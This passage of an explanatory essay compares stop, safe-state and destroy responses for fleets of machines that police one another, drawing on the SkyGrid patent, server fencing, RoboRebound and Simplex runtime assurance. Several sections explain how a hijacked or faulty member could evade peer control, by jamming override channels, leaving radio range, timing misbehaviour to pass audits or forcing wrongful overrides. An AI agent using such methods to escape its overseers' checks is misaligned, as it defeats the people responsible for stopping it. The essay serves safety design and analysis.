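# Can a Fleet of Machines That Police One Another Fail Safe? Stop, Safe-State and Destroy Responses Compared

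## How a self-policing fleet works and what it can do to a faulty machine

A self-policing fleet is a group of machines that monitor and assess one another and can act against a member. The members may be warehouse robots, driverless cars, aircraft, or software agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) on a shared network. Fleets today mostly rely on each machine checking itself and on a human crew or central computer supervising from outside. Mutual policing is an attempt to avoid depending on either safeguard, because someone who takes over a machine can switch off its self-checks, and someone who takes over the central computer controls the whole fleet.

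The fleet acts against a non-conforming machine, one whose behaviour departs from its specification because of a fault, tampering or its own decisions. Its peers can respond in three ways. A stop response halts the machine at once, wherever it is, usually by cutting power or control. A safe-state response puts it into a condition that should carry little risk and from which people can recover it. A destroy response damages or deletes it so that it cannot act again.

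In this example, 20 delivery drones are flying over a town, each in its own corridor of air, when one of them, drone 7, leaves its corridor and keeps going. Delivery drones already fly over towns, and Gunn (2026), in *Amazon expanding drone deliveries to 500 cities*, reported in August that Amazon was expanding its drone service to nearly 500 places across the United States. The hypothetical part is that the other 19 drones respond to drone 7.

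### The design in the SkyGrid patent

US patent 10,773,381, *Secure distributed system using blockchain for self-policing of autonomous agents*, describes such a fleet in detail. SparkCognition, a Texas artificial-intelligence company, filed for it in November 2017, and the patent office granted it in September 2020 to SkyGrid, a company in Austin. The application behind the patent, which has the same title (Husain, Ali and Schmidt, 2019), first describes a problem with a robot that polices itself. An attacker can alter its code or feed it a fake satellite-positioning signal, and the robot will then do harm while faithfully following its instructions.

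So the inventors have the drones monitor one another. Each drone carries sensors that can detect others nearby, and it regularly sends the group an observation report giving its own position and activity, those of any drone it has detected, or both. It uses a private cryptographic key to mark each report as its own. Drones exchange keys when they join the group, which may happen when they switch to autonomous flight, and they can leave when a person takes back control.

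Every drone holds incoming reports in a buffer until other reports match them, and in the simplest version two machines must agree. If two drones place drone 7 at slightly different points, but within a set distance of each other, their reports count as the same sighting. The buffer drops any report that no other drone confirms in time.

Confirmed sightings go into a shared blockchain ledger, and each drone stores all or part of it. Each block of entries carries a hash, a short code computed from the block's contents and the previous block's hash, so changing an old entry invalidates every later hash. If two drones write different blocks at nearly the same moment, the chain forks and the fleet keeps whichever branch grows longer. The ledger protects entries against later tampering but does not check whether they are correct, so a mistaken sighting that two drones agree on is stored as securely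 as a correct one.

The ledger can also hold the behaviour criteria, the rules against which the fleet judges each member. These may require something (always stop at stop signs), forbid something (never exceed a speed limit), or apply only under a condition. SkyGrid's conditional examples include an altitude above 1,000 metres within 2 kilometres of a naval vessel and a rule about arming weapons near one, so the inventors plainly intended the system for more than parcel delivery. For drone 7 the rule is "stay in the corridor". Any of its peers can calculate its average speed and direction from two confirmed positions and the time between them, then compare the result with the rule. Where there are too few sightings to tell, a peer may presume that the machine conforms, so a drone that none of its peers can see could go unchallenged.

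A drone that finds drone 7 in breach reports it to the others, which count these reports and act once the count passes a further threshold. They can fly into drone 7's path, attach a tether to it, or send it override messages "out of band", meaning on a different radio frequency or by a different protocol from the fleet's ordinary traffic.

A separate override unit inside drone 7 receives these messages. It has its own receiver, processor, memory and actuator, and Husain and colleagues isolate it physically or logically from the main computer so that a hacker who captures the drone does not also capture the override. The unit checks that each message comes from a recognised member, adds it to a vote count, and acts once the count meets its criterion. The criterion can be a set number of votes, with or without a time limit after which the count resets to zero. It can also combine conditions,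 such as a simple majority of the group plus one vote from a trusted infrastructure device like an airport sensor. The unit may count a trusted device's vote twice.

The inventors' main argument for the system is that it has no single master device for an attacker to tamper with. The mixed criterion reduces this advantage, because if an override needs the airport sensor's vote, anyone who stops the sensor from voting blocks every override. The trusted devices may also have no override unit of their own, in which case the fleet cannot override one that malfunctions.

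SkyGrid adds that, in some versions, a hacker would have to control or fool more than half of the group to prevent the rest from disabling a captured machine. To force a wrongful override instead, the hacker would need only as many machines as the voting threshold requires. The result would be a false accusation, in which the fleet judges a conforming machine to be non-conforming.

### Safed, stopped or destroyed

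The override unit then responds at one of three levels of severity, which correspond to the three responses above. The mildest puts the machine in what the patent calls a "safed condition". A switch disconnects the motors and control surfaces from the main processor and connects them to the override processor, which flies the drone to a safe location and lands it. If the machine carries weapons, the unit disarms them. Someone can then collect the machine and reset it by hand. This response is technically demanding, because an override unit sealed off from the drone's own sensors would need some other way to determine its location.

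To stop the machine, the unit can instead cut the actuators off from all control signals, the power supply, or both. The shutdown is immediate, and SkyGrid says it happens "with no concern of reaching a safe location". A gentler option is to brake the machine or shut off its thrust. In the most destructive responses, the unit short-circuits the power system to disable it permanently, or sets off an explosive charge that destroys at least part of the machine.

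A machine can carry more than one override actuator, and its peers choose between them by the type of message they send. Enough reports of a minor deviation put the machine in the safed condition, while enough reports of a major deviation stop, damage or destroy it. The patent's example therefore groups an emergency stop with an explosion, although people can often undo a stop but never an explosion.

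The claims, the part of a patent that fixes its legal scope, partly separate them. They cover a vehicle that disables a function temporarily in response to one set of messages and permanently in response to another, and one claim specifies that temporary disabling requires fewer messages. Destruction was added to the claims between filing and grant. The published application claimed an override unit that would "initiate an override procedure", while the corresponding granted claim covers one that will destroy at least a portion of the vehicle.

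The patent describes only a design and reports no prototype, simulation or flight trial. Its "implementations" are variants of the invention, which is what the word means in patent language. The patent sets out clearly what a self-policing fleet would have to contain, but it is not evidence that one works.

### Over a river and over a school

Aviation regulators already require graded responses to a straying drone, but they put people in charge, whereas the patent gives that role to peer machines. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's guidance, *AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment*, describes a flight volume, which may be a corridor, where the drone normally flies. A contingency volume surrounds it, and a strip of ground beyond that serves as a buffer. When the drone strays into the contingency volume, the remote crew must apply contingency procedures to bring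 it back or end the flight safely. If these fail, or the drone nears the contingency volume's outer edge, the crew must begin emergency procedures before it crosses that edge. Automatic features may assist the crew, and some drones have a flight termination system that ends the flight outright.

The CAA's stages depend on where the drone is, and the buffer gives it somewhere to come down. The patent's stages depend on how serious the deviation is under the rules for that machine. Classifying a deviation as "minor" or "major" doesn't account for what is below the machine when the override unit acts, and for drone 7, what is below matters at least as much as the deviation.

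Suppose the votes reach the threshold while the drone is over the river or the school. A stop response cuts the motors, and the drone falls into the water or onto the school's roof or playground. With a safe-state response, a drone over the river flies to the bank and lands, but one over the school must first fly across the grounds to reach an empty spot, even though it may still be faulty. A destroy response drops the pieces into the river or scatters them over the school, across a wider area than the whole drone would have hit, perhaps with a burning battery among them.

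### What it means to fail safe

Engineers do not all use the term "fail-safe" in the same way. Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body, has entries that define it differently. Electropedia's *fail-safe* (2015) defines it as "capable of preserving safety in the case of failure", and a note adds that the safe conditions should be defined for the particular application. Electropedia's *fail-safe* (2017) applies the term to whatever is "able to enter or remain in a safe state" when a failure occurs. The older definition concerns only the outcome, but the newer one also requires a safe state that the machine can reach, and a machine 60 metres up may not have one.

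Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, found the literature on automated vehicles full of such terms, often without any definition, and proposed a stricter set. A safe state, for them, is one in which a system poses no unreasonable risk. They then assign each combination of faults *f* a value *o(f)*. It is 1 if the system stays in a safe state and still does its job, 0 if it stays in a safe state but no longer does its job, and −1 otherwise. Where the job continues, they compare the available performance with the nominal performance, the level expected of a fault-free system. Applied to a drone that loses a rotor, the scheme comes out like this:

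| Term | Condition | The drone after losing a rotor |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | *o(f)* = 1, performance at least nominal | completes its delivery as usual |
| Fail-degraded | *o(f)* = 1, performance below nominal | completes its delivery slowly |
| Fail-safe | *o(f)* = 0 | gives up the delivery and lands |
| Fail-unsafe | *o(f)* = −1 | crashes or flies on out of control |

Fail-safe and fail-operational are therefore different goals. A fail-operational machine keeps working after a fault, while a fail-safe one gives up its work to stay safe. Stolte and colleagues also insist that each label holds only for stated combinations of faults. A drone may be fail-safe for a lost rotor but fail-unsafe for a lost rotor together with a dead radio, and one combination the designers overlooked is enough to invalidate the label for the whole system.

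The label also depends on what one counts as the system. Stolte and colleagues give the example of a steering system with two motors, one of which goes limp after a fault. The limp motor is fail-safe. The steering as a whole is fail-operational if the other motor can supply all the force needed, and fail-degraded if it can supply only enough to steer safely. Likewise, if drone 7 lands harmlessly, it is fail-safe, while the fleet is fail-operational if the remaining 19 drones can do the work of 20, and fail-degraded if they cannot.

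Road vehicles have a further term, the minimal risk condition, for the state an automated vehicle should reach when it cannot continue its trip. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines it as a "stable and stopped state of the vehicle that reduces the risk of a crash". Stolte and colleagues warn that a minimal risk condition is not necessarily safe, because a reduced risk may still be unacceptably high. On 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for driverless systems. Draft guidance on those systems, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises, uses the term "mitigation risk condition" and gives as possible end states a halt in the traffic lane,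 on the shoulder or in the nearest parking spot. A car can come to rest where it is, but a drone that stops in mid-air still has to land.

For a self-policing fleet, the definition of failing safe must also cover errors in the policing. Such a fleet fails safe if danger to people stays within an accepted limit when a machine goes wrong, when the fleet misjudges it, or when the response goes wrong. Regulators set limits of this kind. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) sets a target of fewer than one death per million flight hours among people on the ground who are not involved in the operation.

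### What divides the three responses

Much of the disagreement about what to do with drone 7 depends on how far one trusts the other 19 drones. They may be wrong about it, and some may have a Byzantine fault, meaning they could behave in any way at all, including sending false information to the others. If false accusations are common, a response that people can reverse looks much better than one they cannot. The case for an irreversible response is stronger if false accusations are rare and a captured drone can do great harm in the seconds it takes to reach a landing site.

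A response that is safe for one drone may not be safe for 20. A single event or defect, such as a bad software update or a jammed positioning signal, can make many machines fail or err together. Such a common cause could set off 20 responses within a minute. EASA already recommends that operators who fly many drones in relation to one another, as in a light show, examine common-cause failures.

The case for destruction also depends on whether destruct mechanisms work when needed and don't trigger otherwise, and rocketry and munitions have records of both. If the members are AI agents, the patent's assumption that every member will vote and every accused member will submit also needs testing. If a fleet is to have an irreversible response, someone has to decide what evidence justifies it and whether machines may order it without a person.

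## The case for stopping the machine

A stop requires the least knowledge of the three responses. Drone 7's peers need only a way to disconnect its motors, and don't have to work out what has gone wrong with it, where it is heading or where it could land. A switch in the power line can disconnect the motors whatever the faulty controller's software is doing. A stop also takes effect quickly, and operators can test it on the real machine as often as they like, since the machine usually still works afterwards. If an accusation proves false, somebody restarts the machine and the fleet has lost a little time.

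The case for stopping is strongest for a machine that is harmless when it stands still, such as a warehouse robot on a level floor, and weakest for a drone in flight. Computer scientists and machine builders developed much of it for equipment that stays on the ground.

### Halting before an error spreads

*Fail-Stop Processors* (Schlichting and Schneider, 1983) proposed building reliable systems from computers that halt automatically after any internal failure, before its effects become visible. The rest of the system then has to deal with only one kind of failure, a computer that has stopped sending anything. Without this guarantee, programs may have to guard against Byzantine faults, in which a computer can send different figures to different neighbours, and such programs are complicated.

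A year later Schneider, in *Byzantine Generals in Action*, listed three properties of such a "fail-stop" processor. It halts instead of producing an erroneous result that other processors could see. The others can tell that it has halted. Part of its storage stays readable after the failure, so that another processor can take over its work. Schneider conceded that real processors have none of these properties, and that no finite amount of hardware can supply them completely, because enough failures would disable the error detection. Engineers can build only an approximation, which works as long as no more than *k* components fail.

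Schneider's construction tolerates *k* failures by running the same program on *k* + 1 processors and storing its results on 2*k* + 1 others. To tolerate one failure, two processors run the program and three store the data. Whenever the program writes a result, the storage processors compare the requests from the two program processors. If the requests match, they save the result. If the requests differ or one is missing, they record a failure, send halt messages and accept no more writes. A working program processor halts once it has received *k* + 1 halt messages, or two in this example, because at least one must have come from a working machine.

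Two copies of the program are enough because the storage processors don't have to work out which one is right. A disagreement proves that one has failed, which justifies a halt. To continue with the correct answer, the system would need a third copy to break the tie. When up to *k* copies can fail, detecting an error takes *k* + 1 copies and outvoting it takes 2*k* + 1, so stopping requires fewer copies than correcting. This advantage only partly applies to a fleet, because Schneider's system halts both copies, including the sound one, while the fleet has to pick out drone 7 from the other 19.

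In Schneider's design, a faulty program processor that ignores the halt messages does no harm because the storage no longer accepts its results. But a robot that ignores a halt message can still drive into someone, so for robots the stop has to act on the motors.

### Stopping with and without control

Machine builders distinguish three ways of stopping a machine, which come from IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarises them for the company's robot arms. A category 0 stop removes power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the robot to an orderly halt and then removes power. A category 2 stop also brings it to an orderly halt but leaves the power on.

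Cutting the power immediately is the cruder option. According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, each joint brakes as fast as it can in a category 0 stop, so the arm may leave its programmed path, while in a category 1 stop it stays on the path. Universal Robots still uses category 0 when the arm exceeds a safety limit or the safety-related parts of the control system develop a fault. An orderly halt depends on a working controller, which can't be relied on in those situations. Peer machines trying to stop a hijacked robot face the same problem, since the hijacker may control the computer that would carry out the gentle stop. The options are to cut the power or to fit the robot with a second, isolated computer to do the braking.

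Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, an emergency stop must end the dangerous process "as quickly as possible, without creating additional risks". The regulation exempts machines on which an emergency stop would not lessen the risk. Releasing the stop device may permit a restart but must not cause one. The regulation also treats emergency stops as a backup to other safeguards, not a substitute for them.

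A separate rule requires remote-controlled mobile machines to stop automatically if, among other things, they receive no validation signal within a set time. These machines therefore need continuing permission to run.

### Shutting off a computer that has gone silent

Servers in a cluster already stop one another. The computers in a cluster can take over each other's work, and Red Hat's *Fencing* describes how they deal with a member that no longer responds. They usually cut its power, which administrators call STONITH, for "Shoot The Other Node In The Head".

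Suppose a database runs on server A, and server B stops receiving messages from it. A may have crashed, or the network between them may have failed while A continues to write data. If B starts its own copy of the database while A is still running, the two copies can corrupt the data, a situation known as split brain. To prevent this, B first cuts A's power through a separate device, such as a remotely controlled power switch, and starts the database only after confirmation that A is off.

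B never determines whether A was at fault, and a healthy server that has only lost its connection also loses power. The damage is temporary. LINBIT's *2-node Pacemaker Clusters* explains that the server that lost power reboots, copies the newer data from the surviving server and rejoins the cluster. Because the response is reversible, the cluster can act on evidence that would be far too weak to justify a permanent one.

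Fencing works only if the means of stopping a server is independent of that server. Red Hat rules out devices that log in to the target and tell it to shut down, because the target may be unable to respond. The fencing device must not rely on the cluster's own network, and each server needs at least one device that doesn't share its power supply. SUSE's *Fencing and STONITH* warns that if a server and its only device lose power together, the cluster keeps trying to fence the server indefinitely while all its other resource operations wait. Fencing is easy to test, and unlike an explosive charge, it can be tested repeatedly on the same machine. Red Hat's setup instructions include a trial in which the administrator has the cluster reboot one of its own members.

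With two servers, the scheme can also shut down healthy machines. If the link between them breaks while both are working, each stops receiving signals from the other and sends a command to cut the other's power. Usually the faster server shuts down its peer and stays on. But if each server has its own fencing device, both commands can succeed and leave both servers off, as Digimer (2014) told a user on a mailing list for cluster administrators in *Stonith & two nodes cluster*. LINBIT describes a slower version, in which the server that lost power reboots, still can't reach its peer and fences it. The peer then reboots and does the same, and the cycle continues until the network recovers or an administrator intervenes.

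The standard remedy is a quorum, which normally means more than half of the members. Only a group with a quorum may fence machines outside it. If a cluster of five splits into three and two, the three can shut off the two, but the two cannot shut off the three. Two separate groups can never both hold a majority, so they cannot shut each other off. A fleet of 20 drones could apply the same rule. If it split into 12 and 8, the 12 could shut off the 8. If it split into two groups of ten, neither could shut off the other.

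When two servers lose contact, neither has a majority, so administrators use delays instead. LINBIT recommends waiting a few seconds before any fencing, to let brief faults pass, and longer before fencing the busier server, so that it can act first. A rebooted server waits until it can reach its peer before it starts anything, which keeps the two from rebooting each other in a loop.

These precautions assume that servers may break down but won't be used to attack one another. By default, any server in the cluster can operate any fencing device, and the quorum rule is part of the cluster's own software. An attacker who controlled one server could ignore the rule and switch off the rest.

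### RoboRebound and permission that expires

*RoboRebound* (Gandhi, Cai and colleagues, 2025) presents a stop response for robot fleets in which some members are hostile. Other defences leave the hostile robot running and have its peers ignore it. *Byzantine Resilience at Swarm Scale* (2023), for instance, describes a protocol in which robots share accusations and use them to build a blocklist. This deals with false reports, but a blocklisted robot can still move. Warehouse robots at Ocado, an online grocer, can travel at 8 metres per second, and Gandhi and colleagues point out that a hijacked one could knock over shelves or ram other robots.

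Their attacker can take over up to *f* robots and reprogram the main computers, but doesn't have the time or equipment to alter the hardware. Each robot therefore carries two small trusted chips whose programs nobody can change. One sits between the sensors and the main computer, and the other sits between the main computer and both the motors and the radio, so everything the robot senses, does or transmits has to pass through one of them. Without the sensor chip, a hijacked robot that was about to move left could falsely report a strong wind from the right, which would seem to explain the movement.

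The main computer keeps a log of sensor readings, motor commands and radio messages, apart from the messages used in the audits themselves. Each trusted chip meanwhile keeps a running hash of the data passing through it, linked in the same way as the blocks in SkyGrid's ledger. The hash starts at *h*₀ = 0, and for each new entry *dᵢ* the chip computes

*hᵢ* = *H*(*hᵢ*₋₁ ‖ *dᵢ*),

where *H* is a hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. On request, the chip issues its latest hash with an authentication code, which it computes from a secret key that the main computer never learns, so a hijacker can't pass off an altered log as genuine.

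Every few seconds the robot sends several neighbours the latest stretch of its log to audit, with a checkpoint that records the controller's state at the start of that stretch. Each auditor loads the checkpoint into its own copy of the control program, feeds in the logged inputs and compares the resulting commands with those in the log. It also checks the hashes. The same program with the same starting state and inputs should produce the same commands, so any difference means the robot has departed from its program.

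If everything matches, the auditor returns a token. The token names both robots, so a hijacked robot can't sign its own or use another robot's. It also records the time on the audited robot's motor chip. Schneider had warned that timeouts require synchronised clocks, because two processors might otherwise disagree about whether a third has halted. RoboRebound avoids this problem by using only one clock for each robot. If the audit fails, the auditor sends no token, so the robots don't have to make or count accusations.

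The motor chip periodically checks that it holds recent tokens from at least *f* + 1 different robots. Since at most *f* robots are hostile, at least one token must come from an honest auditor. When too many tokens have expired, the chip erases its key for the mission, stops forwarding commands and triggers what Gandhi and colleagues call Safe Mode. Safe Mode can be anything from a simpler controller to a kill switch, and it is a stop response when it is a kill switch.

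In the SkyGrid patent, a machine keeps going until enough of its peers vote to stop it, whereas in RoboRebound the peers vote to let it continue. A hijacker who jams the override channel or moves the machine out of range could escape SkyGrid's votes, but the same tactic triggers a shutdown under RoboRebound.

### A limit on misbehaviour

Gandhi and colleagues call their guarantee bounded-time interaction. Suppose a hijacked robot issues its first wrong command at time *t*. Any log segment containing that command fails the replay, and honest robots issue no token for it. Hostile robots can supply at most *f* tokens, one fewer than the chip requires. The robot's earlier tokens all expire by *t* + *T*, where *T* is the period for which a token is valid. The robot can therefore misbehave for at most *T*, but the system doesn't prevent misbehavior during that time.

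Prevention would require several computers to agree on every command before the robot carried it out. If they were all on the same robot, an attacker with access to it could take them all over. If they were on other robots, each command would depend on a radio link, and a robot that lost contact even briefly could crash without an attacker. So the peers check afterwards, and the design relies on the robot's limited speed to keep the damage small in the meantime. The University of Pennsylvania's *Resilient Execution with Bounded-Time Recovery (REBOUND)*, which describes the group's earlier work, says that many systems can tolerate a brief disruption because inertia or thermal capacity keeps them from changing state very quickly.

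How brief the misbehaviour has to be depends on the machine. Gandhi reports that REBOUND limited it to tens of milliseconds in a simulation of a Volvo car's internal network. RoboRebound's windows are longer because tokens have to outlast the interval between audit requests, which was four seconds in most of the experiments. An Ocado robot can travel 32 metres in four seconds, which in many warehouses is enough to reach a shelf, another robot or a person.

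### What ran in simulation and what ran on hardware

All the tests of whole fleets were simulations. To test an attack, Gandhi and colleagues simulated 25 robots flocking towards a destination in an arena 100 metres square. After 15 seconds, an attacker took over one robot and used it to broadcast false positions in the other robots' names, so that the others treated their way as blocked. Without RoboRebound, they were still keeping away from the destination when the run ended at 150 seconds. With it, the hijacked robot briefly disturbed the formation before its tokens ran out, and the others finished roughly where they would have without an attack. Gandhi and colleagues present this result as an illustration and base their security claim on the argument about tokens.

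They also simulated fleets of 16 to 324 robots to measure the load the audits added. The audits used more radio capacity than the flocking messages did, but only a small share of what was available. At constant spacing, the load on each robot levelled off as the fleet grew, because robots interact only with neighbours in radio range.

No robot crashed in these experiments, and RoboRebound never shut down a healthy one. That is encouraging, but the runs normally lasted 50 seconds, or about 12 rounds of audits. The largest run, with 324 robots, had about 4,000 rounds in total. A rate of one wrongful shutdown per 100,000 rounds could easily have gone undetected. In a warehouse with 1,000 robots working around the clock, that rate would mean about 200 wrongful shutdowns a day.

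The hardware tests covered the trusted chips. Gandhi and colleagues fitted a pair, costing about €3.16 each, to SecBot, their laboratory's wheeled robot. The sensor chip needed 106 lines of code and the motor chip 145, few enough for someone to check thoroughly. From measured running times, they calculated that a robot with ten peers in range and *f* = 3 would use at most 17.28% of the motor chip's capacity and 5.99% of the sensor chip's. These results make it credible that cheap chips are sufficient. The tests didn't include an attack on a fleet of physical robots, where radio interference and worn parts would make it much harder to keep the rate of wrongful stops low.

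### Where stopping is not enough

A hijacked robot passes every audit as long as it follows its program, so the attacker can wait until it is beside something fragile before making it misbehave. Gandhi and colleagues accept that a robot could crash into another before its tokens expire, and suggest keeping more distance between robots. That helps where only robots are present, but people who walk among them won't reliably keep the same distance.

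Replay also has limits. It works only with deterministic controllers, which always give the same output for the same state and inputs. It tests only whether the robot followed its program, so a programming error that all the robots share will pass every audit. A fake satellite-positioning signal will also pass, because the sensor chip certifies whatever the sensor delivers. SkyGrid's drones might catch the fake signal because they observe each other's positions from outside, whereas RoboRebound's auditors examine only the log. Laser scanners, which some robots use to navigate, produce more data than such small trusted chips can handle, and a more powerful chip would be harder to verify.

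The rule that silence means stop also stops healthy robots. With *f* = 3, a robot needs four auditors within reach, so one that explores a distant corner alone will lose its tokens. Raising *f* protects the fleet against more hijacked members but makes it easier to strand an honest one. Hostile robots could also cut a healthy robot off from other auditors by surrounding it. Gandhi and colleagues consider this unlikely to work because radio usually reaches past the nearest neighbours, and they cite an outdoor trial with near-perfect transmission within 20 metres. That doesn't help against a jammer, which could leave every robot in the area without tokens at about the same time.

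Unnecessary stops also give people a reason to weaken safeguards. Pilz, a maker of industrial safety equipment, criticises the "dogma of the fastest possible shutdown" and notes that people who blame safety devices for lost production have an incentive to tamper with them. Pilz has a commercial interest in more elaborate systems, but the concern is reasonable. If a warehouse loses dozens of healthy robots a day to expired tokens, its managers may well make the tokens last longer, which would also give a hijacker more time.

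Aircraft are the clearest exception, since drone 7 would fall on whatever was below it if its motors stopped. A driverless car that stops at once may also come to rest somewhere dangerous. RoboRebound allows for this, because its Safe Mode can hand over to a simpler controller. When drone 7's tokens expired, it could start landing instead of cutting its motors. Its peers would do the same job as before, but the drone would need a trusted backup that could find its position, choose a landing site and fly there. That backup is unlikely to fit into 145 lines of code.

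## The case for bringing the machine to a safe state

An abrupt halt can make many machines dangerous, including a drone in flight. If two robots are carrying a heavy load and one loses power, the load may fall. The safe-state response instead gives control to a simpler system, which brings the machine to rest in an orderly way.

Bringing the machine to a safe state has a record in service, unlike SkyGrid's design. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out during a hard turn in an F-16 over Arizona, and the jet dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) calculated that the jet was about to hit the ground, rolled its wings level and pulled it up, less than 3,000 feet above the desert. Cutting the engine would not have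 helped. Like a stop, the rescue didn't depend on diagnosing why the pilot was no longer flying the jet.

### A simple controller on standby

Auto GCAS is an example of runtime assurance, in which a separate mechanism checks a running machine's commands and replaces the dangerous ones. The Simplex architecture is the version closest to what a fleet would need. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) put its age at about 20 years.

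In a Simplex system, a primary controller does the ordinary work. It can be a person, a neural network or any program too complicated to verify, because the safety argument doesn't depend on trusting it. A backup controller does one thing, such as braking to a hover, and engineers usually verify it in advance. A monitor takes each command from the primary controller and predicts where it would put the machine. If the backup could still bring the machine to a safe state from there, a switch passes the command to the motors. If not, the switch gives control to the backup.

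The main benefit is that the primary controller, the difficult part of the software, no longer needs a safety proof. Commercial aviation requires evidence that any failure will occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and engineers often cannot produce that evidence for a neural network. With Simplex, they verify the backup, the monitor and the switch, and don't have to repeat that work when the primary controller changes. RoboRebound's trusted chips save effort in the same way. Hobbs and colleagues caution that runtime assurance should add to confidence in the primary controller rather than replace it.

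Two features of the F-16 system would have to change in a fleet whose peers could trigger the backup. An F-16 pilot can interrupt a rescue or turn Auto GCAS off, which helped pilots to trust it, but a hijacker must not be able to do either. The backup must also keep control until a release condition is met, such as an inspection by a person. Hobbs and colleagues call such systems latched, and they call a system unlatched if it returns control to the primary controller as soon as the machine is out of danger. An unlatched backup would return control of drone 7 to its hijacker after every rescue.

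### The last safe moment to switch

A machine can be within its limits but no longer able to avoid breaking them. A car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything yet, but no brakes will stop it in time. Hobbs and colleagues therefore define two sets of states. The allowed set *A* contains every state in which the machine is currently within its limits. The safe set *S* is a part of *A* that the machine will never leave once the backup is in control.

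Let *x* be the machine's present state, *p* the command from the primary controller, *b* the command from the backup, and *F*(*x*, *p*) the state that the monitor predicts one time step after command *p*. The command *u* that reaches the motors is then

*u* = *p* if *F*(*x*, *p*) is in *S*, and *u* = *b* otherwise.

A machine that starts in *S* will stay there, however bad its primary controller is, as long as the monitor's predictions are accurate. The monitor lets a command through only if it predicts that the next state will be in *S*. If it blocks the command, the backup takes over while the machine is still in *S* and keeps it there.

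Suppose drone 7 is flying straight at the edge of the airspace it must not leave. Let *d* be its distance from the edge, *v* its speed and *a* the deceleration that the backup can achieve. It needs *v*²/2*a* metres to stop before it can turn back, so it is in the safe set when

*d* ≥ *v*²/2*a*.

A drone flying at 15 metres per second and braking at 3 metres per second squared needs 37.5 metres to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the drone covers 1.5 metres between checks. When the drone is 40 metres from the edge, the monitor predicts that 38.5 metres will remain at the next check and lets the command through. At 38.5 metres, it predicts that 37 will remain, which is too short a distance to stop in, so the backup takes over immediately and stops the drone one metre short of the edge.

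That last metre depends on the value of *a* being right. If a tailwind reduced the deceleration to 2.5, the drone would need 45 metres and would stop 6.5 metres past the edge. Engineers therefore switch early by a fixed buffer, and 10 metres would have been enough here. A larger buffer causes more unnecessary rescues, however, and one pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn Auto GCAS off. Its developers had pilots dive at the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. Based on the results, they set the system to act only when less than 1.5 seconds remained. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes a related trade-off that engineers still face, in which switching rules worked out in advance are quick to check but often too cautious.

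For many machines, nobody can write the safe set as a formula. The monitor can instead simulate the backup's whole manoeuvre from the predicted state. It lets the command through only if the simulated path breaks no limit and ends in a state where the backup can keep the machine indefinitely. A car can end parked, a fixed-wing aircraft circling and a spacecraft in a safe orbit. The simulation can be short because it has to run only until the machine reaches that state. If a later simulation finds no safe path, the machine can still follow the last one found.

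Voting takes longer than a check by an onboard monitor. If drone 7's peers take three seconds to match their reports and count the votes, the drone flies another 45 metres in that time, so it needs a margin of 82.5 metres instead of 37.5. SkyGrid's peers start counting only after a drone has broken a rule, so the edge of the corridor must be at least that far inside the boundary the drone must not cross. The CAA's contingency volume is meant to provide this margin.

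### Where a driverless car should stop

The mathematics applies only once someone has decided which states are safe. For cars, the usual answer is the minimal risk condition. The term comes from J3016, a vocabulary for driving automation that the engineering association SAE maintains and last revised with the International Organization for Standardization (SAE International, 2021). Under J3016's grading, a Level 3 system needs a person ready to take over on request, while a Level 4 system must reach a minimal risk condition by itself. Which condition qualifies depends on the failure and the surroundings.

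Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, argued in a 2022 post for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society that this leaves the term without a minimum standard. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, or a blizzard blocks the road, no driver could reach the shoulder, and Smith accepts that stopping in the lane may be the best outcome. The harder example is a collision with a deer that destroys the car's sensors. The shoulder is free and the wheels still work, but the system can't tell whether the way is clear, so it stops in the lane.

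Smith would call that stop the "attainable" minimal risk condition, the best this system could do in its damaged state. The "expected" condition is what a working system could have done with the same car on the same road, which here means reaching the shoulder. The gap between the two counts as a failure of the driving system, even if a forgivable one. Smith proposes that, at a minimum, a car must stop outside the active traffic lanes unless the road, or some part of the car other than the driving system, prevents it.

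Without a minimum standard, the definition becomes circular. A system that can only stop in its own lane would always reach its own minimal risk condition, so it would qualify for Level 4, and no systems would remain in Level 3. Smith concedes that the proposal requires distinguishing the driving system from the rest of the car, which is hard to do. A brake actuator, for example, could belong to either. Smith repeated the proposal in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* after Waymo's robotaxis stopped in intersections and traffic lanes during a power cut in San Francisco.

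The United Nations rules of June 2026 do not clearly set a minimum standard for a safe stop. The text for driverless systems, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists as Regulation 185, covers cars, buses, lorries and small four-wheelers. A companion technical regulation, according to the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, requires a car whose human fallback doesn't respond to bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition". Unlike the older "minimal risk condition", this term doesn't imply that the risk is as low as possible. In April, two months before adoption, SAE pointed out in a proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) that the draft didn't define an unsafe place to stop, and that manufacturers would not have to report a car that reached its mitigated risk condition in one. Manufacturers must still show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk, as UN News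 (2026) reported. That should in principle cover where a car stops, but each manufacturer is left to make its own case.

Drone 7 needs a minimum standard for its safe state for the same reason. If any state the override unit can manage counts as safe, then so does coming down in the school playground. A better rule would require the drone to land away from people unless weather or airframe damage makes that impossible.

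### The Cruise robotaxi

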